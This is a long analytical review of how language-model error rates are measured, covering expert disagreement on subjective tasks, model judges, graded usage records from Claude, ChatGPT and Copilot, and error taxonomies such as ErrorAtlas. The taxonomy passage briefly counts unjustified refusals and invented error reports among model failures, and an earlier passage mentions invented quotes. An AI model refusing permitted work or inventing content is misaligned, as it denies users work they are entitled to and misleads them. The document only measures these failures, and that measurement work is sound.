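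In subjective analysis, a model can be marked wrong for giving an answer that most experts would accept. Suppose that 60% of experts read the last line of a poem as hopeful and 40% read it as bitter. A model that always answers "hopeful" gives the most popular reading, but its error rate will be 40% if a study compares each answer with the view of one randomly chosen expert.

No model could do better without knowing which expert would grade it. An expert taking the same test would do worse, with an error rate of 48%, because that is how often one of two randomly chosen experts picks "hopeful" and the other picks "bitter" (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%).

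Researchers often let a panel vote on the right answer. This lowers the model's error rate, although neither the poem nor the model has changed:

| The "right" answer comes from | Model that always says "hopeful" | Randomly chosen expert |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 40% | 48% |
| Majority of 3 experts | 35% | 47% |
| Majority of 25 experts | 15% | 43% |
| Majority of all experts | 0% | 40% |

An error rate on a subjective task means little without the panel's size and how often individual experts fail the same test. A model with a 40% error rate may be performing poorly, or it may agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other.

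Kappa gives some idea of how evenly opinion is divided. Assume that there are two possible answers, that each is the popular one equally often, and that a share *p* of judges always picks the popular one. Two judges then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while guessing would give 50%. Correcting for chance gives:

κ = (2p − 1)²

A 60–40 split gives a kappa of only 0.04. The lay readers' kappas of 0.07 to 0.22 in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study correspond to splits between about 63–37 and 73–27. The experts' kappas for writing quality correspond to splits between about 82–18 and 91–9. This conversion is rough, because real pairs vary in how much they divide opinion. But it suggests that even a critic who always sided with the expert majority would disagree with an individual expert on about 9% to 18% of pairs.

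The same arithmetic can make error rates appear to rise as tasks become more subjective. Suppose experts split 95 to 5 on whether a review is positive and 60 to 40 on whether it is sarcastic. If one expert grades the answers, a model that always picks the majority label will have an error rate of 5% on the first question and 40% on the second. This may explain part of ChatGPT's large shortfall in recognising emotion in the 2023 test described earlier.

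### Models as raters and critics

Jiang and colleagues collected enough opinions to study disagreement among annotators. For each of 50 open-ended requests, they took 15 responses and had 25 people rate each one from 1 to 5. They also had 25 people choose the better response in each of 500 pairs. The annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

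The researchers compared the average human rating with three kinds of model score: scores based on the probability that 56 language models assigned to each response, scores from six reward models (trained to predict people's preferences), and scores from four model judges. All of these scores matched human ratings less closely when people disagreed more or when the responses were similar in quality.

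This is direct evidence that models evaluate contested writing less reliably, but some of the drop would occur even if the models were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose a judge's scores typically differ from the human average by 0.5 points. If the human averages typically vary by 1 point across responses, the two sets of scores will have a correlation of about 0.89. If the study keeps only responses of similar quality, so that the averages vary by 0.25 points, the correlation will fall to about 0.45 because the judge's errors are the same size but the differences it has to detect are smaller.

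Criticism involves more than giving a rating. According to *Fabula*, a comparison of human and model passages found that models in late 2023 could not reliably apply tests designed for creative writing. The EQ-Bench scores suggest that some of the problem remains, since a critic who ranks routine model fiction above fiction from *The New Yorker* misses something professional readers value.

Models can nevertheless be excellent close readers. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 could readily recognise AI writing and could often name the company or human author behind a passage without a list of candidates. This task requires attention to style, but it has a factual answer. The model did less well with little-known authors, as models do with other rare facts. Its success suggests that poor literary judgments don't always come from failing to notice features of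 the text.

### Opinions with checkable parts

Some people argue that an opinion can't contain an error, because there is no fact for it to get wrong. Others reply that most opinions rest on checkable claims. The librarian's question about fines shows how both can be right.

A model might call a library's late-fee policy fair because, at 20 cents a day, a child would have to keep a book more than seven weeks past its due date to exceed the $10 limit and lose the card. That is true for one book, but a child who returns five picture books eleven days late will owe $11. A librarian can accept or reject the conclusion about fairness, but simple arithmetic shows that the reasoning contains a mistake.

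In a hypothetical set of 100 replies to this question, 20 make a false claim, cite an invented study or fail to mention children's cards. The other 80 have none of these faults, but one expert disagrees with the conclusion in 32 of them. The error rate is 20% if only checkable faults count and 52% if disagreement counts too. A study that reports both figures lets readers decide which one matters to them.

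Several studies have at least partly separated the two. Mazeika and colleagues counted unusable files separately from poor quality, so readers can see which failures depended on taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked judges which passage in each pair was better written and which was closer to the original author's style. For the second question, the judges were also given the original passage, so they had something closer to a reference answer.

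Experts and lay readers still differed on which passage was the better imitation. Experts chose the human passage in 72.0% of pairs, while lay readers chose it in 52.7%. The experts agreed with one another no more strongly on this question, with a kappa of 0.54 to 0.58.

Breaking a judgment into specific questions doesn't always help. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts answered yes or no about one quality at a time and still agreed only weakly. The programmers who judged whether a design rule applied to a particular problem agreed much more, perhaps because a design rule refers to something people can point to in the code, while they have to judge "good pacing" by feel. Checking a quotation, or whether an essay discusses the two poems it was supposed to, should be closer to the programmers' task.

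Such checks matter because fluent writing can hide plain errors. When leading models explained how they had recognised Gemini's writing, they mentioned invented quotes as well as clichés. These explanations don't show how often Gemini invents quotes, because nobody checked them against a sample of its articles to find out.

### Why failures cluster on matters of taste

Disagreement between judges accounts for some of the failures, as the poem example shows, but it can't account for all of them. Although Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts disagreed with each other on some pairs, when the models had only a prompt, a majority of the experts preferred the human passage in more than four out of five pairs.

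The models' training may explain much of the rest. Developers can't run a test on an opinion, so they have to rely on reward models. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reward models learn mainly from cases where one response is clearly better or most people agree, which would make them poor at judging close calls. The weaker correlations fit this account, but a proper test would train one reward model on clear cases and another on the full range of opinions, then compare them.

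In creative writing, GPT-4o lost badly to trained writers but slightly beat them after being fine-tuned on an author's books. Its earlier failures therefore can't have come from a fixed limit on what it could write. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed habits, such as cliché and ornate phrasing, that had made its writing recognisable as AI-generated.

The fine-tuned model may instead have learned more about each author. Fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompts contained, while the human writers received only the excerpts in the prompts. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on good books by other authors. If experts still preferred its work, removing bad habits would be the better explanation.

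Models may also make predictable choices. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) gives its main finding in its title, and that finding would help to explain why some stories have predictable endings. Changing how a model picks its words doesn't seem to be enough to make its responses varied. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method meant to add variety, and most responses remained very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's own human trials never showed that it increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Their reworded prompts did make the responses more varied, without clearly producing more ideas.

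Finally, context can be missing here, as it was for the library's database, because a model often has no information about whose taste it has to satisfy. *The Reader is the Metric* found that one group of readers, most of them lay people, valued accessible prose and a rich vocabulary. A story written for them may bore a literary critic. Advice about fines has the same problem, since a library that needs the money may want a different answer from one that wants every child to keep borrowing.

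## Records of real use: graded conversations and users' own reports

The experts in these studies judged stories written in response to prompts that a researcher had chosen. Records of real use contain whatever people asked for, but they seldom show which responses failed. Companies try to identify failures by having a language model grade each conversation, or by looking for signs of the user's opinion, such as a thumbs-down or an annoyed reply. A few researchers have asked users directly.

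### A million conversations graded by Claude

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, took a random sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and a million records from its API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. Both samples cover one week in November 2025. Claude then answered a fixed set of questions about each conversation, including whether the task had succeeded. Apart from the counts, all these figures for Claude.ai are Claude's estimates:

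| | All conversations | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 999,875 | 147,984 | 26,460 |
| Failures | 33% | 39% | 22% |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Freedom to make decisions (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Software requests failed almost twice as often as everyday ones, which agrees with the common view. The gap doesn't seem to come from how much the user left open, because Claude had about as much freedom in both groups. Length also explains little of it, since software requests were only slightly longer than average but failed 6 percentage points more often.

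Specialised subject matter may explain some of the gap. Prompts below high-school level had a success rate of 70%, compared with 66% for those at college level, a drop of less than one point per year of schooling. The two groups in the table are 4.7 years of schooling apart, so on this trend schooling would account for less than 5 of the 17 points between them.

Schooling is a crude measure of difficulty, though, because it describes how hard a prompt is to read. A twelve-year-old could understand the librarian's question about fines, which has no agreed answer. Appel and colleagues also chose these two groups for their contrast, so other types of work may differ by much less than 17 points.

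Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations, most of which had also used Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's (2026) summary of the report, so the model was largely grading its own work. The team compared Claude's grades with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and found that a simple question about success worked better than a detailed one. They aimed only for "directional accuracy", meaning that the measure should point in the right direction even if its level is off. They don't report how often Claude missed a failure or marked a success as a failure, so the true failure rate could be well above or below 33%.

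Some failures are also easier to see in a transcript than others. A programmer whose code crashes may paste the error message into the chat, while someone who gets poor advice about sleep may never mention it. This could make coding help look worse than personal advice even if both failed equally often.

The API records had a much higher failure rate, at 51%. Their tasks were shorter, averaging 1.7 hours of human work, so length can't be the reason. Their larger share of computing tasks (52%, compared with 36% on Claude.ai) explains little of the gap. If computing tasks failed 39% of the time on both platforms, and the failure rate for other tasks was also the same on both, the difference in mix would raise the API failure rate by less than two percentage points.

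Appel and colleagues suggest that people in a chat can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. Claude may also have marked sound intermediate steps as unfinished tasks, because each record contains only a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job.

### Longer tasks

In the API records, about 40% of tasks that would take a person under an hour failed, compared with roughly 55% of those that would take more than five hours. The increase is much smaller than it would be if the risk of failure built up with each step. A five-hour task made up of five one-hour tasks, each with an independent 60% chance of success, would fail 92% of the time. Perhaps most failures have little to do with length, or a record from a five-hour job often covers only one step of it.

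METR, the organisation that had maintainers review AI patches, measures the effect of length under controlled conditions. It gives models a fixed set of software tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Appel and colleagues calculated a similar figure from their records:

| Measurement | Task length at which half fail |
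|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours |
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| API records | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai conversations | About 19 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figure is only for comparison, because Anthropic released that model after the sampled week. Both models are now a year old, and newer ones can complete longer tasks.

The 19-hour figure comes from extending a straight line, and even the 3.5-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the overall API results. If half of 3.5-hour tasks fail, tasks averaging 1.7 hours should fail less than half the time, but 51% of them failed. This may be because the line was fitted to averages for each kind of task, so a rare kind could count as much as a very common one.

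Users also help in ways that METR's tests don't allow. A librarian who builds a lending system in a chat might ask for the tables, check them, and only then ask for the loans screen. Claude could record this as one long task that succeeded, although the librarian divided up the work and caught the mistakes. People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude.

### How users' choices affect error rates

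People tend to stop asking a model for things it does badly. If it twice gives a librarian the wrong SIP2 message number, the librarian may ask a colleague the third time. The records then contain fewer questions of that kind, so the model's error rate looks lower than it would be across everything the librarian needs to know.

A better model can have the opposite effect, because people trust it with harder work. Suppose that a new model makes fewer errors than the old one on both short and long tasks, and its users respond by bringing it more long ones:

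| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on short tasks | 10% | 5% |
| Error rate on long tasks | 70% | 40% |
| Share of tasks that are long | 20% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 22% | 26% |

The overall error rate rises even though the new model is better at everything. Appel and colleagues warn that more capable models might therefore show no improvement in records like theirs.

Users seem to match models to tasks. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on data from February 2026, found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Among API users, the share using Opus rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour earned by the workers who usually do the task. If people made similar choices in November, software requests failed more often even though they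 went to the stronger model more often. The gap between software and other work might then be wider if every request went to the same model.

Error rates also depend partly on the user. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had success rates about 5 points higher than those of newer users, and 3 points higher when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task. They may have learned to write better prompts. But people who had poor results and left within six months aren't in the data, which would raise the success rate of those who stayed even if nobody learned anything.

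The latest success rates for different kinds of task are still those from November 2025. Neither *Learning curves* nor the report that followed it, in which Anthropic classifies conversations by what Claude produced, gives new ones. As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic had not updated the index since 26 June.

Selection can also distort comparisons between types of task. A bad birthday poem takes ten seconds to reject, so asking for one is worthwhile even with a 30% chance of success, but few people would hand over their tax return at those odds. If people choose tasks this way, usage records will show a high error rate for poems and a low one for tax returns, because users will have submitted only the tax returns they thought a model could handle.

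### What users' reactions show

A user's next message often shows whether a response was good. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied use of OpenAI's chatbot up to July 2025. The sample contained 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. A co-author explains in *chatgpt really does offer mundane* that GPT-5 classified messages by topic, purpose and how satisfied the user seemed.

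By mid-2025 there were more than four good interactions for every bad one, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT* gives ratios for the best and worst topics. Converting the ratios to percentages gives:

| Topic | Good interactions per bad one | Bad share of all good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | More than 4 | Less than 20% |
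| Self-expression | More than 7 | Less than 13% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 27% |
| Multimedia | 1.7 | 37% |

Technical help again scores poorly. The high score for self-expression is weaker evidence about creative work, because OpenAI's category covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, and requests to write fiction are counted under writing.

The percentages also leave out interactions with no clear sign of satisfaction. If 100 conversations contain 35 good interactions, 5 bad ones and 60 unclear ones, the ratio of good to bad is 7, but only 35% are known to have gone well. Self-expression had the best ratio of any topic, yet Solveo reports that conversations in which people were "Expressing" themselves were rated good less often than those in which they were "Asking" for information or advice. Leaving out the unclear interactions may explain this discrepancy.

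Asking also scored higher than "Doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something. In a passage quoted by National Review, Chatterji and colleagues add that direct feedback from users also favoured Asking. So people were more satisfied with advice than with finished work, although advice is often more subjective.

Users can be satisfied with wrong answers, so a conversation in which someone thanks ChatGPT for a wrong date counts as a good interaction. The user's next message is also less informative in ordinary use than in an experiment. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), adding that message raised a classifier's accuracy at detecting satisfaction from about 75% to 95% on one research dataset. On conversations from a public chatbot, where people did not have to explain what was wrong, a similar score rose only from 65 to 71 out of 100. Those classifiers were much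 weaker than GPT-5, but even a perfect classifier can't detect dissatisfaction that users don't express.

The average failure rate also depends on who is using the chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a separate study with the same main title, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between 55% and 64% were for personal use, compared with 35% in Anthropic's November sample. If personal requests fail 22% of the time and all others 39%, as in Anthropic's two contrasting groups, the same model would fail 33% of the time overall when 35% of requests are personal, but 29% when 60% are.

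The participants were paid online workers, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. Still, researchers can check individual cases in donated conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that outsiders can't re-analyse the conversations behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports.

### Feedback by type of work

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied conversations between Americans and Microsoft's free chatbot, Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024. They selected about 100,000 at random and another 100,000 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. GPT-4o matched each conversation to activities from a list of 332 and judged whether Copilot had completed the user's task.

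Copilot did best at writing, explaining and communicating, and worst at generating images and analysing data. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings followed a similar pattern. These results fit the common view of technical work but not of creative work, where writing was among Copilot's best tasks and generating images among its worst.

Tomlinson and colleagues ranked the activities by multiplying the completion rate by the share of conversations in which Copilot could do at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity can therefore rank low because Copilot helps with only a small part of it, even if that help is sound.

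Judging completion was also difficult. When researchers later tested the grader on another set of conversations, its agreement with human graders was low, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.12. The humans' agreement with one another was also low, at 0.25. However, activities with higher completion rates tended to get more thumbs up, with a correlation above 0.75. These findings are compatible because random grading mistakes average out over many conversations. A consistent bias, such as grading images more harshly than emails, would not average out.

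Conversations averaged about three activities on the user's side and six on Copilot's. If Copilot got a calculation wrong in an otherwise well-written report, the failure counted against both writing and data analysis. The real difference between the two may therefore be larger than the difference in their published scores.

There is some evidence of selection here too, since people used Copilot more for activities in which it could do a larger share of the work (a correlation of 0.64). They may have learned where it was useful and, by the time of this study, already stopped using it for some of the things it did worst.

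### What 25 students reported

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked users what they wanted and whether they got it. They built a browser extension that links a ChatGPT conversation to the user's own account of it and a rating from 1 to 5. Twenty-six students at an American university took part for two weeks, and 25 of them supplied the 194 conversations in the final analysis. Two researchers read each conversation but counted it as a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that the goal had not been met.

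By that standard, 45 conversations failed, or 23%, even though the average rating was 4.19. The failure rates by type of request were:

| Request | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 8 of 25 | 32.0% | 17% to 52% |
| Information and explanation | 21 of 78 | 26.9% | 18% to 38% |
| Writing and editing | 7 of 26 | 26.9% | 14% to 46% |
| Brainstorming | 2 of 13 | 15.4% | 4% to 42% |
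| Mathematics | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 3% to 36% |
| Planning and advice | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 4% to 29% |

The paper reports a failure rate of 11.8% for mathematics, but the total of 45 failures is correct only if two of the 16 mathematics conversations failed, which is 12.5%. Two of the six requests for summaries also failed.

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook one. For a measured rate *p* in *n* conversations, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

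(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For coding, p = 0.32 and n = 25, which gives an interval of 34.4% ± 17.2 points, or 17% to 52%. The same calculation for planning gives 4% to 29%. The intervals overlap from 17% to 29%, so the students' results are compatible with coding and planning failing equally often.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, so the gap needs its own interval. The measured gap is 20.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 41. A study would need roughly 60 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the conversations were independent, but each student supplied about eight on average. One student with a difficult coding project could account for several of the eight failures.

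The students also chose which conversations to submit. Ojewale and colleagues asked for any that seemed worth reflecting on, good or bad, so students may have left out routine exchanges. If they reported coding mainly when it went wrong and planning mainly when it went well, that alone could have produced the order in the table.

Conversations with a follow-up prompt failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those that ended after one response. This gap could exist even if longer exchanges help, as Appel and colleagues suggest, because people often follow up when the first response was bad. Suppose that 40 of 100 first responses are bad, and users follow up on only those 40, fixing 25. Then 37.5% of the conversations with follow-ups fail and none of the others do, even though follow-ups reduced the total number of failures from 40 to 15.

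Follow-ups were most common in coding, at 80% of conversations, and least common in brainstorming, at 31%. One student's coding problem remained unsolved, and they eventually switched to another programming language. Five of the eight coding failures were of this kind, with repeated attempts never producing a usable result.

### Errors that users miss

Only 7 of the 45 failures were mainly factual errors. In 15, ChatGPT had misinterpreted the request, for example by treating a quoted passage as the student's own writing. The other causes were:

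- repeated attempts that led nowhere (10)
- dissatisfaction with no clear cause (11)
- a refusal or something ChatGPT couldn't do (1)
- missing or inadequate sources (1)

Users are much better placed to notice a misunderstanding than false information, because they know what they asked for but usually don't know the answer when they ask for a fact. The higher count for misunderstanding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is the bigger problem, and Ojewale and colleagues treat 7 as a minimum for the same reason.

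If students noticed 90% of misinterpretations but only 30% of factual errors, the true numbers would be about 17 misinterpretations and 23 factual errors. Factual errors would be more common whenever students were less than about half as likely to notice them as misinterpretations. Nobody has measured how likely the students were to notice either, but people in the 2024 *Nature* study often accepted wrong answers to easy questions even though they had been asked to check them.

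Students gave conversations with factual errors an average rating of 3.57, compared with 2.80 for those with misinterpretations, perhaps because they noticed only some of the factual errors. One student continued through 16 follow-ups and gave a rating of 4, which on its own would suggest success, but noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate. Another found that some section numbers came from an older edition of a text, an error that only someone with the newer edition would notice.

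Missed errors also affect the comparison between types of request. Users can tell that something is wrong when code doesn't run, but a false explanation of a biology paper can look just like a true one. If students noticed every coding failure but missed 16% of those in information requests, the true failure rate would be 32% for both. User reports are therefore poor evidence that models fail less often on factual questions than on code.

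### Creative requests, advice and design decisions

In these records, creative requests did not clearly fail more often than other work. Writing was among Copilot's strongest activities, and the students reported few failures in brainstorming. Their writing and editing requests failed at the same rate as requests for information, although a sample of 26 could easily miss a difference.

One reason may be that users have lower standards than experts. In the June report, Anthropic found that more than 80% of Claude conversations that produced creative writing were for personal use, and that the most common subjects were fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Someone who writes fan fiction for fun may be happy with a story that a literary editor would reject. These users are probably closer to Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay readers, who were much easier to please than the experts.

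Brainstorming also has an advantage because the user needs only one useful idea, whereas a program fails if any essential part does. If a model offers ten ideas and each has an independent 20% chance of being useful, the list will contain at least one useful idea 89% of the time. Users would therefore count most of these conversations as successes, although 80% of the ideas fail.

Advice did well in both Ojewale and colleagues' small sample and OpenAI's records, contrary to what the common view predicts for subjective analysis. But users judge advice within minutes, and the consequences of bad advice can take months to appear. For example, a student who is happy with a revision plan in March may still fail the exam in June. Much of the advice in these records is also about everyday matters, such as what to cook for dinner, and requires no expert interpretation.

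Language models' feedback may be less useful on specialised work. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), administrative staff rated Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, as clearly useful for getting feedback. Their ratings rose slightly over time, while scientists' ratings fell. The study attributes this to Copilot's limited help with complex, research-related feedback. The ratings measure how useful staff found the feedback, not how often it was wrong.

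The records contain almost nothing about design decisions in programming. The most common task in Anthropic's November sample was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about 10% of API records. Neither Anthropic's software group nor the students' coding category separates these repairs from choices about how to structure a program. Users may also not notice a poor structure for months, as with the library's redundant column.

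Anthropic has most of what it needs for a better test. The June report rates how much Anthropic's model decided for itself when producing each of 31 kinds of output. The model decided least for mathematics, translation and short answers, and most for apps, websites, games and presentations. Publishing success rates for the same categories would show whether conversations fail more often when the user leaves more decisions to the model. To separate the effect of freedom from that of difficulty, Anthropic would have to compare requests for the same kind of output, such as a website request that includes a detailed plan and one that gives only a title.

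## Studies that label each error: what goes wrong, and whether models share it

The students who reported on their own ChatGPT conversations noticed about twice as many misread requests as factual errors, perhaps because false facts are easier to miss. Some researchers avoid this problem by starting from answers that failed a test and working out what went wrong in each.

One kind of error can make up a larger share of a model's errors even as it becomes less frequent. Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers out of 1,000, 100 of them because of a false fact, and its successor gives 50 wrong answers out of 1,000, 40 of them because of a false fact. The share of errors caused by false facts rises from 50% to 80%, but the share of all answers with such an error falls from 10% to 4%.

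Knowing the kind of error helps in choosing a remedy. Suppose a model designs the library's database with no place for reservations. Giving it a manual will help if it lacked information on how to store them, but not if it missed the word "reservations" in the prompt.

### Labelling 7,000 failures

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a language model label about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of error types it produced. The team, from IBM, Stanford and MIT, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the analyst model. It works like this:

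1. The analyst model receives the task, the failed answer, any reference answer, and up to three correct answers by other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer needs, such as a formula or a step in an argument, and checks the failed answer for each item.
3. It describes the first major error in a short label, such as "Incomplete solution set".
4. It groups the labels from all the failures into categories, revising them as it goes through further batches.
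5. It assigns each label to one category. Repeating steps 4 and 5 within a category produces subcategories.

The team sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. The most common of the 17 categories were:

| Category | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Left out something the task needed | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstood what the task asked for | 11.5% |
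| Logical reasoning error | Drew a faulty inference | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | Mistook one thing or concept for another | 9.0% |
| Computation error | Got a calculation wrong | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | Broke a rule about format | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant content | Added material nobody needed | 7.1% |
| Factual error | Stated something false | 5.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | Left out a necessary explanation or step | 5.0% |
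| Counting error | Counted too many or too few cases | 4.7% |
| Answer selection error | Picked the wrong option or label | 4.4% |

The other six are wrong names or symbols in code (3.2%), misuse of software tools (2.8%), faulty unit conversions (1.8%), unjustified refusals (1.4%), reports of errors that don't exist (1.0%) and failures to spot errors that do (0.7%). The paper also lists the categories, supposedly in order of frequency, starting with logical reasoning errors, so the ranking at the top is uncertain.

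Omissions and misreadings together make up 27% of the failures, almost five times the share of factual errors. If a model failed 20% of the same mix of tasks with the same pattern of errors, it would fail about 3% of the tasks by leaving something out and 1% by stating a false fact.

The breakdown of errors depends heavily on the mix of datasets, though. Fourteen of the 35 test whether a model can operate software tools correctly, and eight are medical. On three difficult exams in mathematics, science and general knowledge, logical errors made up 35% of failures and computation errors 22%, compared with 8% for omissions and 6% for misreadings.

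### Omission, misreading and missing knowledge

In one error classed as an omission in the paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all positive whole numbers satisfying a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 and worked out that they could go in three orders, but gave only one order as its final answer.

In another, someone asked what Tasmar contains. GPT-4o correctly named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained what the drug does. It failed because it left out the 13 inactive ingredients listed in the reference answer, such as talc and lactose. That omission would matter to someone with a lactose intolerance, but many people who ask would be satisfied with "tolcapone".

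The example of a misreading is a question about a 1931 speech in which Stalin recalls Russia's "continual beatings" by foreign powers. It asks which later foreign-policy decision the phrase best supports, and the reference answer is the creation of the Warsaw Pact. DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik, which fits the speech's theme of backwardness but was hardly a foreign-policy decision. The model had correctly described the Warsaw Pact as a military alliance against NATO, so looking up the history would not have helped.

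Despite these cases, missing knowledge may still be a common cause of error. On the three exams, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues classed only 3% of failures as factual errors. But when people examined GPT-4o's mistakes on one of those exams, MMLU-Pro, they attributed 35% to a lack of specific knowledge. ErrorMap's results were similar to the human analysis when it built categories for MMLU-Pro alone. Many gaps in knowledge probably fall under other headings in the general list, since a model that hasn't learned a rule may draw a faulty inference or misidentify a concept without stating an obvious falsehood.

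The boundary is also unclear in other studies. The knowledge failures in *KLEAR* include 395 responses that never addressed the specific knowledge the question required. The model may have lacked that knowledge or failed to identify it as relevant. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) concludes that models fail because they misapply knowledge rather than lack it, yet it attributes some errors to missing knowledge of the mechanism behind an effect. More usefully, it found that better models made fewer mistakes about a problem's scope and variables, while mistakes about how the variables relate persisted.

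### How far to trust the labels

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the labels mainly with a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which accepted 89% of the analyses behind ErrorAtlas. Given a choice between the assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The team also ran the analysis again with reworded instructions and compared 100 examples by hand. The old and new labels described the same underlying fault in 45% of cases, differed only in how specific they were in 30%, and named different errors in the remaining 25%. The list of common errors is more reliable than the label on any particular answer, since a larger sample and new wording reproduced 88% of the categories.

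Even the published Stalin example contains a mistake. The analyst model wrote that DeepSeek-V3 never mentioned the Warsaw Pact, when DeepSeek-V3 had considered and rejected it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also found models unreliable at assigning error labels directly, especially detailed ones, although it studied debates between models, which are probably harder to analyse than a single answer.

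Recording only the first major error avoids counting one early slip again at every step that depends on it, but it misses later errors that have a separate cause. Suppose that 40 of 100 failed answers misread the request and 80 contain a false fact, so 20 do both. If the misreading always comes first, the labels will show 40% misreadings and 60% false facts, although 80% of the answers contain a false fact.

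ErrorAtlas also provides little evidence about errors in stories, opinions or the design of larger programs, because most of its datasets have reference answers and its programming sets consist of short functions. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) treats the 17 categories as labels that researchers chose, which only approximate the underlying ways models fail. A different mix of tasks could change the categories needed as well as the percentages.

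### A thousand small web applications

Misreadings are easier to identify when the request consists of tests. In *Tests as Prompt*, Cui (2025) gave 19 models 1,000 tasks. Each prompt was a pair of tests, and the model had to write a small web application that passed both. Sixteen of the models had ten tries at each task. Most tasks caused few failures, but nearly every attempt at a small cluster of tasks failed, and some were never solved.

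In one of the hard tasks, a customer submits a support ticket without a title. The test required the application to send the ticket to the server, which would reject it, and then display "Title is required". All the models without extended reasoning wrote code that checked for a title first and never contacted the server. Checking first is common practice in web development because it saves time, so the models had probably seen it often in training. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 solved the task, although o1-preview made the same mistake in one published attempt.

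The error resembles the advice to walk to the car wash, where the answer follows a familiar pattern and misses a detail in the prompt. It is a technical failure, but the models could write code to contact a server. Only 172 of the 160,000 programs had syntax errors.

For seven weaker models, Cui then changed individual lines of the tests to suit the code, for example by accepting different wording on the page. Llama 3.1 405B's failure rate fell from 70% to 12%. This shows that many of the programs had only narrowly failed, but not that they were good, since changing a test to fit a program is almost bound to help. A company whose other software depends on the exact wording would still count them as failures.

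The model o1-preview failed 4.8% of single tasks but 34.8% of prompts that combined two tasks, whereas independent failures would give a rate of 9.4%. In one combined prompt, the model's program left out an error message that the tests required, although the model had solved both tasks separately. This is direct evidence that more stated requirements can raise the error rate, at least for a model from 2024.

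### Whether models fail on the same questions

When two models are both wrong, they can give the same wrong answer or different ones. If one gives 09 as the SIP2 message for a loan and the other gives 17, both are wrong, but the librarian can see that they disagree, whereas if both give 09, nothing looks wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often their answers match when both are wrong.

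In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

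Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A date one year off will attract more people than one a century off. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers closer to the truth. Their results show that models often share mistakes, but not how much of this overlap comes from similar training.

Some questions defeat every model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested large groups of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the mathematics:

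| Task | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming problems | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
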